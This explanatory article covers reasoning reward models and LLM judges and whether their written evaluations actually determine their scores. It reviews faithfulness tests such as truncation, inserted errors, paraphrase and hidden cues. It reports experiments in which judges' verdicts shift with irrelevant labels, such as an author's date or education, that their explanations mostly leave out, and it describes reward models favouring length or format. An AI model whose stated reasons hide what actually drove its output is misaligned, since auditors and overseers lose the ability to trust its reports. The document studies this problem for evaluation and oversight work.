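# Whether a reward model's written reasoning determines its score, and how latent-variable training tries to link the two

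## Reward models that write an evaluation before scoring

A reward model assigns a quality score to a response, usually text that a language model wrote. Developers use the scores to train that language model or to pick the best of several responses. Most reward models output only a number. A newer kind writes an evaluation, with criteria and comments on each response, before giving its score. People can read the evaluation, but training uses only the score.

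Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which responses are better and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

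That algorithm is usually a policy-gradient method. It samples several texts from the model, then changes the model's parameters to make texts with above-average scores more probable and texts with below-average scores less probable. Developers can also use it to train a model to write better evaluations, because it works for any text that can be sampled from a model and scored.

A policy gradient doesn't use the reasons behind a score. If a reward model gives high scores to long answers, the language model learns to write long answers, even if people don't want them. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective for this reason.

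### Preference data

In an invented example, the prompt is "A coat costs 40 euros after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" Answer 1 gives 50 euros in one line, since 40 is 80 per cent of 50. Answer 2 fills three tidy paragraphs with headings, adds 20 per cent to 40, and gets 48 euros. An annotator works out the sum and marks Answer 1 as better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's mark make up one item of preference data.

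For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert reports that when annotators grade answers from 1 to 5, developers commonly discard the grades and keep only which answer scored higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of judgements, and notes that the choice of source limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to prefer a certain format without learning to detect subtle factual errors.

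Annotators also have preferences they weren't asked to apply. Lambert mentions preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and answers that only start well. A hurried annotator might well have picked Answer 2.

Most preference data record which answer was chosen but not why. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is one exception. Its annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for every judgement. The reasons average about 30 words, and each pair took an average of 12 minutes. Because written reasons take so long to collect, most developers have many correct rankings but no correct evaluations. A model that writes evaluations therefore has to learn from something other than examples of good ones.

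### The scalar model

The rest of the discussion uses four symbols from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The input *x* is the prompt and the candidate answers, and *y* is the human ranking of those answers. The scalar rewards *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …) are real numbers, one for each answer. The trace *z* is the evaluation the model writes before it scores the answers.

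A scalar reward model has no *z*. A language model computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, and normally uses it to predict the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace the prediction layer with a scalar head, a single layer that multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. They usually take the score at the last token of the answer. In the coat example, suppose the model outputs *s*₁ = 2.0 and *s*₂ = 1.0.

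The Bradley–Terry model gives such numbers a meaning. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace it to the prediction of matches between players. Each contestant has a strength, and the gap in strength fixes the probability of a win:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

If two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73.1 per cent. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A scalar reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

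Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator had preferred Answer 2, it would have been 1.31, and the correction to the two scores would have been larger.

For rankings of more than two answers there is an extension, the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If *y*ᵢ is the answer in place *i* and there are *k* answers,

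$$P(y \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

Suppose the example also has an Answer 3, a guess of "about 45 euros", with a score of 0. The probability that Answer 1 ranks first is *e*²/(*e*² + *e* + 1) = 0.665, and the probability that Answer 2 then ranks ahead of Answer 3 is 0.731. The order 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, while the reverse order has probability 0.024. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

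Kendall's tau is a cruder measure of fit. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings get 1 and reversed rankings get −1. Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and scores of 2, 1.9, 1.8 both have a tau of 1 with the human order, but the probability of that order under Plackett–Luce is 0.486 for the first set and 0.193 for the second.

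How much the gaps between scores matter depends on how the scores are used. Sun and Shen argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, which seems correct for picking the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*RRC*, 2026) also want the gap between two scores to reflect how much better one answer is, since the size of each training update depends on that gap.

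### The generative model, or LLM judge

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary prediction layer and gives its verdict as text. Any capable chat model can do this without further training, and is then usually called a large language model (LLM) judge. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge is instructed to compare two answers, explain briefly, avoid being influenced by their order or length, and give its verdict using a fixed mark for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. In Lee and colleagues' more structured template, the model first writes down criteria in order of priority, then evaluates every answer against them, then gives each a score from 0.0 to 10.0.

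In a trace of that kind for the coat, the model might write that the correctness of the final figure matters most, that Answer 1 correctly divides 40 by 0.8, and that Answer 2 uses the wrong base by taking 20 per cent of the discounted price. It might then give scores of 9.0 and 2.0. These are verbal scores, which the model generates token by token like any other text.

Developers can also train such a model with a policy gradient. Lee and colleagues trained one of their comparison models this way, using Kendall's tau between the verbal scores and the human ranking as the reward.

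Training another model on the judge's verdicts is awkward because the algorithms need a number for every sampled answer. A common workaround is to use the probability that the judge assigns to the token for "this one is better" when it compares the answer with a reference answer. According to Wang and colleagues, that probability often collapses when the judge reasons in writing first, so it is no longer a usable measure of quality. Presumably the written reasoning has already determined which answer wins, leaving little uncertainty in the verdict token.

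One paper trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative model ranked answers much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper calls this experiment preliminary, though two earlier studies it cites found the same. Its remedy is to have the judge only compare answers, and to reward each answer by how many of the other sampled answers it beats. This raised the trained model's result on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent.

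### The hybrid

The third design combines written reasoning with a real-valued score. A generator reads *x* and writes the trace *z*. A scorer then reads *x* and *z* and outputs *s* through a scalar head. In the example, the generator writes the paragraph about 40 divided by 0.8, which may end with the scores 9.0 and 2.0. The scorer reads the prompt, both answers and that paragraph, and outputs 2.0 and 1.0.

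Such a model gives verbal scores in its written evaluation, *z*, and outputs scalar rewards separately. The two can disagree, and only the scalar rewards are used to train another model.

| Design | Input to the score | Text produced | Number used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | *x* | none | *s*, from the scalar head |
| Generative model, LLM judge | *x* and *z* | *z* and a verbal score or verdict | the verbal score, or a figure computed from the verdict |
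| Hybrid | *x* and *z* | *z*, often with verbal scores in it | *s*, from the scalar head |

Lee and colleagues give some evidence that the scalar head improves scoring. They trained a generative model to rank answers, along with a scalar model that read exactly the same text before scoring, including the evaluation. The scalar model matched the human rankings markedly better than the generative model. Writing out a number from 0.0 to 10.0 in tokens seems to be a poor way to convey what the preceding text contains.

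### What developers want from the trace

One reason to write an evaluation first is to improve accuracy on hard comparisons. A scalar model has to judge the coat problem in a single pass, and it can detect the headings in Answer 2 more easily than a percentage calculated from the wrong base. A model that writes an evaluation can do the division before scoring.

Lee and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model on the same data. They tested both on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs that differ in some small point of substance and whose style is often misleading. On mathematics, the scalar model picked the better answer 71.1 per cent of the time and the generative model 90.9 per cent. On the pairs with the most misleading style, the scalar model scored 61.6 per cent and the generative model 75.9 per cent. Training explains only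 part of the generative model's advantage, since the same language model already reached 85.0 per cent on mathematics when it was only prompted to evaluate.

Elsewhere the gain is small or absent. The generative model scored 66.4 on code to the scalar model's 65.0, but it trailed on safety, 93.1 to 94.8, and on a second benchmark, PPE Correctness, where it averaged 64.0 to 65.8. Each figure comes from a single training run. The generative model was also given all the candidate answers together, while the scalar model scored them one at a time, so some of the generative model's lead may come from comparing answers rather than from writing an evaluation.

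Mikhailov and colleagues isolated the effect of writing more cleanly, in judges they had not trained. They asked twelve models for verdicts with and without written reasons and measured agreement with their annotators by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible labels. Writing reasons raised agreement by 1.4 points when the judge handled all five criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 when the judge took them one at a time. The 1.4-point gain overstates the benefit, because three weak models that often failed to produce a readable verdict gained 7 points on average, while six of the other nine got worse. Writing reasons seems to help when a comparison requires working something out, but it does not improve judgments in general.

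The other motive is to make scores easier to audit. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list the single opaque number among the main faults of scalar models and credit written critiques with exposing the rationale behind a judgement. A developer who sees an odd answer score highly could read the critique to find out why before a training run amplifies the mistake.

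An auditor cannot judge a verdict by whether the trace is convincing. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' written reasons without the prompt or the answers and asked which answer the text favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the annotators', readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87 per cent of the texts and the annotators' from 2 per cent. Mistaken verdicts therefore usually come with coherent reasons, but an auditor can still catch the mistake by checking each claim against *x*.

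That check assumes that the reasons in the trace produced the score, and they may not have. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of LLM judges, cites earlier findings by Turpin and colleagues that language models often rely on cues in the prompt and leave them out of their written reasoning. It also cites later findings by Chen and colleagues that newer reasoning models seldom mention a hint even when it clearly changed their answer.

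Suppose the scorer in the coat example gives Answer 1 the higher reward because it is short, but the trace describes dividing by 0.8. An auditor checks the division, finds it correct, and approves. Reinforcement learning then teaches the language model to be brief. On the next problem, where the right answer needs three paragraphs, the scorer gives a short wrong answer the higher reward. The auditor could not have predicted this from the trace, even though every sentence in it was accurate. The trace lacked faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the score.

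In the hybrid design, the scorer reads *x* as well as the trace *z*, so it could in principle take everything it needs from *x*. LatentRM, the hybrid that Lee and colleagues propose, trains the generator to write traces that make the human ranking more probable under the scalar rewards, so the trace and the score are at least trained toward the same objective. That does not by itself establish whether the finished model's score depends on the content of the trace or whether *x* alone would have produced much the same score.

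## What it means for a reasoning trace to be faithful to a score

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the output is correct.

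Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading. Anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so a reader can only judge whether the reasons seem good. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could recognize wrong outputs by the odd highlights, even though the highlighted text played no part in any output. Similarly, a reward model's critiques could help people catch errors and still be unrelated to its scores.

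No short text can describe a large computation completely, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness on some input. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input.

### Five separate properties

Researchers measure several different things and call them all faithfulness. Five properties matter for a reward model, and a trace can have any one without the other four.

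A score depends causally on the trace if changing the trace's content while holding *x* fixed changes the score. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls this necessity. Transcripts alone can't reveal it, because testing for it requires altering the trace and running the scorer again.

Sufficiency means a reader who sees only the trace can work out the score. Jia and colleagues define it as a low value of *H*(*s* | *z*), the uncertainty about the score that remains once the trace is known. They estimate it with a separate language model, so the result measures what the text conveys to an outside reader. Mikhailov and colleagues tested much the same thing by asking people to infer verdicts from judges' written reasons.

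Verbalisation means that the trace mentions the cues that affected the score. If headings raised Answer 2's reward in the coat example, the trace has to mention them.

A trace agrees with its verbal score when its comments support the number that follows them. A trace that describes a serious error in an answer but ends with a score of 9.0 lacks this agreement.

Rationale agreement is how closely the reasons in the trace match those given by human annotators. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the annotators' reasons are evidence about the annotators. Some developers train judges to improve it anyway.

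The traces in the table below are invented. In every row the annotator preferred Answer 1, the one-line answer, because Answer 2 takes 20 per cent of the wrong price. Each trace has only the property named in its row.

| Property | Comments in the trace | Verbal scores for Answers 1 and 2 | What determines the scalar rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | Answer 2 has the friendlier tone | 5.0 and 5.0 | The shorter answer gets the higher reward, and the answer with the longer comment gets a small bonus |
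| Sufficiency | Answer 2 has the friendlier tone | 9.0 and 2.0 | The shorter answer gets the higher reward, and the verbal scores always follow the same rule |
| Verbalisation | Length matters most, and both answers are equally good on it | 4.0 and 6.0 | The shorter answer gets the higher reward |
| Agreement between trace and verbal score | Answer 2 has the friendlier tone | 3.0 and 8.0 | The shorter answer gets the higher reward |
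| Rationale agreement | Answer 2 takes the percentage of the wrong price | 5.0 and 5.0 | The answer with headings gets the higher reward |

In the sufficiency row, a reader can tell from the verbal scores which answer got the higher reward, but only because the generator and the scorer both respond to length. Deleting the trace would leave the rewards unchanged.

An LLM judge's verbal score is its final score, so agreement and sufficiency usually occur together and are easy to confuse. A hybrid also produces scalar rewards, which can rank the answers in the opposite order even when the comments and verbal scores agree perfectly.

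### Why writing the trace first does not make it the cause

The scorer reads both *x* and *z*, so the input can affect the score both directly (*x* → *s*) and through the trace (*x* → *z* → *s*). If all of this influence is direct, the trace has no effect on the score, even though it was written before the score was given.

An experimenter can separate the two paths by pairing each input with the trace from another input. Suppose a judge scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Let *x* be the coat problem with Answer 1, and *z* the favourable trace the judge writes for it. Let *x*′ be the same problem with Answer 2, and *z*′ the critical trace the judge writes for it. The four scores are invented.

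| | Favourable trace, *z* | Critical trace, *z*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, *x* | 8 | 7 |
| Answer 2, *x*′ | 4 | 3 |

In normal use the judge produces only the 8 and the 3. Someone reading the transcripts would see a favourable trace with a high score and a critical trace with a low one, and would naturally credit the five-point gap to the reasons in the text. The mismatched pairs show how much of the gap comes from each path:

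$$\text{effect of the trace} = S(x,z') - S(x,z) = 7 - 8 = -1$$

$$\text{direct effect of the input} = S(x',z) - S(x,z) = 4 - 8 = -4$$

The trace changes the score by 1, and the input changes it by 4. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) averages the same two differences over many questions and calls them the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect, respectively.

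Here the effects add up to the total change of −5, but they don't have to. If the judge gave Answer 2 with the critical trace a 1 instead of a 3, the total change would be −7, and the critical trace would lower the score by 1 with Answer 1 and by 3 with Answer 2. A scorer that checks the trace against the answer might well behave this way, since the criticism is true only of Answer 2.

With a scalar reward model, *S* should be the difference between two answers' rewards, because a trace that raises both equally doesn't change which one scores higher. In the mismatched pairs, the trace discusses an answer that isn't in the scorer's input. This is unusual, and the trace may have less effect on the score for that reason alone.

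Jia and colleagues express the absence of a direct path as completeness, which means that once the trace is known, the input provides almost no further information about the output. They say a faithful trace must meet three conditions, completeness, sufficiency and necessity, and point out that none of them implies another. For example, a judge that gave every answer the same score would trivially satisfy completeness.

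Some researchers don't strictly require the score to depend causally on the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a trace written after the model has settled on an answer could still describe its reasoning correctly. For example, a scorer might detect the wrong base in Answer 2 directly from *x* while the generator independently reports the same error. The trace would be accurate, but nothing would ensure that the trace for the next problem was accurate too. An auditor can rely more on a trace if the score also depends on it.

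### The standard tests and how they can mislead

Most tests of faithfulness come from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out steps before it answers a question. Lanham and colleagues introduced several that researchers still use. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 traces per question, and altered the traces in different ways. The same tests work on a judge if its score replaces the answer.

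In the truncation test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for an answer every time. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the trace didn't change it. The trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) instead recorded the probability of the final answer after each step, which gives every trace its own faithfulness score. An experimenter could track a scalar reward in the same way.

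Truncation can make a faithful trace look unfaithful, because a model that can solve the problem may fill in the missing steps itself. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a similar test, which removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. On traces that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, it ranked a faithful trace above an unfaithful one only 34.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Among correct answers, faithful traces averaged 0.230 on the measure and after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. The human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would say can't establish faithfulness, are unlikely to fully explain this inversion, because Angdembay and colleagues also found it on traces that they had labelled by adding and removing hints.

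Cutting a trace short can also make its analysis appear to affect the score when it doesn't. A judge's trace often ends with its verbal scores, and removing those alone may change the final score.

In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. One question in Lanham and colleagues' paper requires taking 24 per cent of 30 per cent. With the 24 changed to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2 per cent. The eight question sets ranked in nearly the same order as they did under truncation.

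An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the trace may have had no effect or the model may have corrected the mistake in it. For example, a scorer that can do the division should disregard a claim in the trace that 40 divided by 0.8 is 32. A fairer test would also include changes that should affect the score. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, uses both kinds of change, but in the patient's case rather than the trace. Some of its edits alter the clinical evidence and should affect the answer, while others should not.

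The paraphrase test checks whether a trace hides information in its choice of words. A model that hasn't seen the question rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from there and answers. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed. Unlike in most such tests, a changed answer here counts against faithfulness. A scorer that ignored the trace entirely would therefore pass, so the test is informative only if another test has already shown that the trace matters. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with strings of dots and found no gain in accuracy over having no trace, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

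In the hidden-cue test, which Turpin and colleagues used, the experimenter adds a cue to the input, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", selects the cases where the answer switches to B, and checks whether the trace mentions the professor. For a judge, the cue might be a note that an expert wrote Answer 2. This test measures verbalisation and does not by itself show whether the score depends on the trace.

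Testing a faithfulness metric requires traces whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such traces by editing the facts stored in models. In one model the capital of France was changed to Berlin, and in another to London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful only to the first. A sound metric should give the matching explanation a higher score. All seven metrics they tried, including truncation, inserted mistakes and paraphrase, often failed to beat a random baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such checks take their ground truth from particular constructed tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

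Models also tend to use their traces more when they need them more. On seven of the eight question sets, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. The trace therefore probably has the least effect when a strong judge makes an easy comparison. However, how much traces affect answers is only loosely related to how much they improve accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces had the second-largest effect on answers but raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

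Training on unreliable traces may also teach a model to ignore its own written reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models on a task resembling modular arithmetic, with varying amounts of error in the written steps. Beyond a certain error rate, the models' own steps became inconsistent, and altering those steps barely changed the solutions.

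### Does an unmentioned cue prove unfaithfulness?

Under the usual reading of hidden-cue tests, a trace is unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. In their paper measuring direct and indirect effects, Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Many factors influence an answer at once, and a few sentences can't list them all.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of cue: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, and black squares marking the suggested option. When the cue changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of traces failed to mention it. They then replaced each of these traces with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had influenced it despite leaving out the cue.

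The swap gave a similar result. Zaman and Srivastava paired the original question, without the professor's opinion, with a trace the model had written after reading that opinion. The probability of the suggested answer changed measurably for every small model and question set, even though the traces didn't mention the professor, so part of the cue's influence passed through the trace. The cue's direct effect was often about as large, and with the metadata tag it was usually larger.

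The last argument comes from repeated sampling. If a trace omits the cue for lack of space, another attempt might include it. Given 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. For the tag and the black squares, more attempts barely helped the small models. This evidence is weaker for a reward model, because an auditor reads the trace that accompanied the score, not a better one the model might have written.

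The paper's classifier for detecting mentions of a cue was also inaccurate. Only 36 per cent of the traces it marked as mentioning a cue did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the traces that did mention one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on traces containing none of the cue's words, and their findings held.

Suppose the length of Answer 2 makes the generator more likely to look for faults in it. The generator finds the wrong base and comments on it, and the scorer lowers the reward because of that comment. The score depends on the trace even though the trace never mentions length, so an unmentioned cue doesn't prove that the score ignores the trace. But an auditor reading the trace wouldn't learn that long answers get harsher scrutiny, and a language model trained on the rewards could still learn to be brief.

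### How the choice of classifier changes the result

Researchers also disagree about when a trace has acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from 12 models. The traces came from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), and in each one a hint had changed the model's answer. Keyword patterns detected an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of the traces. Adding a vote by three language models on the traces without a keyword match raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge, it was 69.7 per cent.

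The largest gap was for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the combined method put the acknowledgement rate at 97.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 53.9 per cent. In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword patterns count this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young describes the difference as mention versus dependence. Even the stricter classifier judges only whether the text presents the answer as depending on the hint, and in all of these cases the answer had switched to the hinted one.

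The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the combined method and third under Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8 and 74.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 per cent, using different prompts and another version of the model. Young had no human labels, so the study can't establish which classifier is most accurate.

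Some measurements vary much less with the method used to check the trace. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* reports how often a medical trace and its final answer disagree after an edit to the patient's case. The rate was 72.9 per cent when a word-matching rule judged whether the trace reflected the edit, and 74.3 per cent when a language model did. A changed symptom is presumably easier to find in a trace than the influence of a professor's opinion.

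A swap test on a scalar reward needs no classifier because its result is a difference between two numbers. The result still depends on which replacement trace the experimenter chooses. Changing one figure in the coat trace might barely change the reward, while replacing the whole trace with a harsh critique of Answer 1 might change it a lot.

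## Experiments on whether judges' stated reasons drive their verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If a judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot have affected the verdict. An experimenter can still test whether the explanation mentions the factors that did affect the verdict. Several experiments on judges' explanations use prompts that ask for the verdict first, and results from these prompts cannot show whether the stated reasons drive the verdict.

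### Labels that change the verdict but not the explanation

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether judges mention irrelevant information that affects their choices. They added an invented statement about who wrote each answer or when, then asked six language models to pick the better of two answers. A hundred pairs came from ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language answers from Reddit, and a hundred from LitBench, a benchmark of creative writing.

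In one version, the judge read that Response 1 dated from 2025 and Response 2 from 1950. It then judged the same pair with the dates swapped. Other labels gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or attributed the answer to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judge had to give its choice before a brief reason, so the experiment tests only whether the reason mentions the label.

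For dates, the verdict shift rate is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked Response 1 when that response was labelled 2025, minus the percentage when it was labelled 1950. The cue acknowledgement rate is the percentage of all explanations that mention the label. The results for two kinds of label on LitBench were as follows, in per cent.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Explanations that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" | Explanations that mention education |
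|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Qwen3-235B mentioned education more often than any other judge, but most of its explanations for verdicts swayed by the label still left it out. Swapping the labels moved at least 74 of the 100 verdicts towards the "educated" author. Each pair produced two explanations, so at least 148 explanations accompanied a verdict that followed the label. Only 26 of all 200 explanations mentioned education, so at least 122 of the explanations for those verdicts did not.

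Zaman and Srivastava defend reasoning traces that are incomplete. Their defence is less persuasive when the trace omits a label that determines most of the verdicts, as the date did for Claude 3 Haiku.

On ELI5, two judges mentioned the labels much more often. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57 per cent, with shifts of 37 and 32 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B shifted by 30 and 37 per cent but never mentioned the date. Perhaps a date seems a more acceptable reason when the question is factual, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date.

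A judge's mention of a label is also poor evidence that the label affected its verdict. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 per cent of its explanations, while its verdicts shifted by 0 per cent. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46 per cent, with a shift of −3 per cent. Young's distinction between mention and dependence applies here too, but the error is reversed, because the explanations mention a factor that had little or no measured effect. An auditor who trusted them would suspect a racial bias that the verdicts don't show and miss the judges' actual preference for recent or educated authors.

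The verdict shift rate is a net figure. If exchanging the labels moved 20 of 100 verdicts towards the newer date and 5 towards the older one, the rate would be 15 per cent, although 25 verdicts changed. The large rates are therefore minimum estimates of the share of verdicts that changed. The small rates for gender, between −6 and 4 per cent, mean that the judges had no strong overall preference for men or women, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

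### What happens when the judge writes notes first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* also adds labels, but in one of its procedures the judge writes before it decides. Most of its experiments use pairs of summaries of about equal quality, written by the same language model for the same document. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each made 1,000 comparisons per condition.

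The experiment had five conditions. In Blind, the judge saw no labels. In Truth, labels credited candidate 1 to a language model and candidate 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. Flip swapped those labels, and Placebo replaced them with badges that carried no information. In Reveal-After, the judge gave a verdict under the swapped labels and then saw the original ones. In most pairs, a language model wrote both summaries, so neither assignment of the labels was accurate. A judge that ignored the labels should have behaved the same way in every condition.

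The paper compares three prompts. One asks for a verdict and a short explanation. A second names four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) and asks for the same output. The paper calls this prompt structured chain-of-thought, but the printed format still puts the verdict before the explanation.

The third prompt implements Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure with three steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary under the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. The notes are then final. Next, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes. Finally, it combines the scores into a verdict and justifies the verdict from the notes. Gemma 2 9B produced these counts:

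| Prompt | Condition | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Blind | 540 | 460 | 0 |
| | Truth | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| | Flip | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Four criteria | Blind | 97 | 63 | 840 |
| | Truth | 680 | 105 | 215 |
| | Flip | 683 | 107 | 210 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Blind | 34 | 29 | 937 |
| | Truth | 39 | 36 | 925 |
| | Flip | 39 | 38 | 923 |

With the direct prompt, labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judge did not simply favour the summary labelled as a language model's work. If it had, swapping the labels would have moved its choices to candidate 2, but Gemma still chose candidate 1 in 800 comparisons. Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B chose candidate 1 every time under both label assignments, and Qwen2.5 7B chose it 750 times under both. Which summary had which label mattered only for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper is also inconsistent, since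 another of its tables reports the shift in the Flip condition in the opposite direction.

The labels had almost no effect when the two candidates were the same text. Judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons and split the rest nearly evenly. Labels may therefore mainly affect choices between texts that differ slightly.

The paper also measures how much the explanation changes when the verdict stays the same. It turns each explanation into a vector and computes (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for opposite ones. The distance between explanations with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. These figures are probably unreliable. A distance of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors would point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments that reach the same verdict on the same summaries.

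A test with padding gives more plausible values. The experimenters added redundant sentences to one summary and checked whether explanations matched the padding, for example by praising detail. With the direct prompt, padding moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30 to 55 per cent of explanations matched the padding. With the four criteria, 9 to 14 per cent of verdicts moved and 48 to 70 per cent of explanations matched. Naming criteria seems to have given the judges more ways to present length as a merit. With Proof-Before-Preference, at most 2 per cent of verdicts moved and 15 to 26 per cent of explanations matched.

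Proof-Before-Preference also made the judges less likely to revise. After they were shown the original labels in Reveal-After, they changed 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 76 to 85 per cent under the direct prompt. Some of the changes under the direct prompt may come from being asked again, because a second question can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

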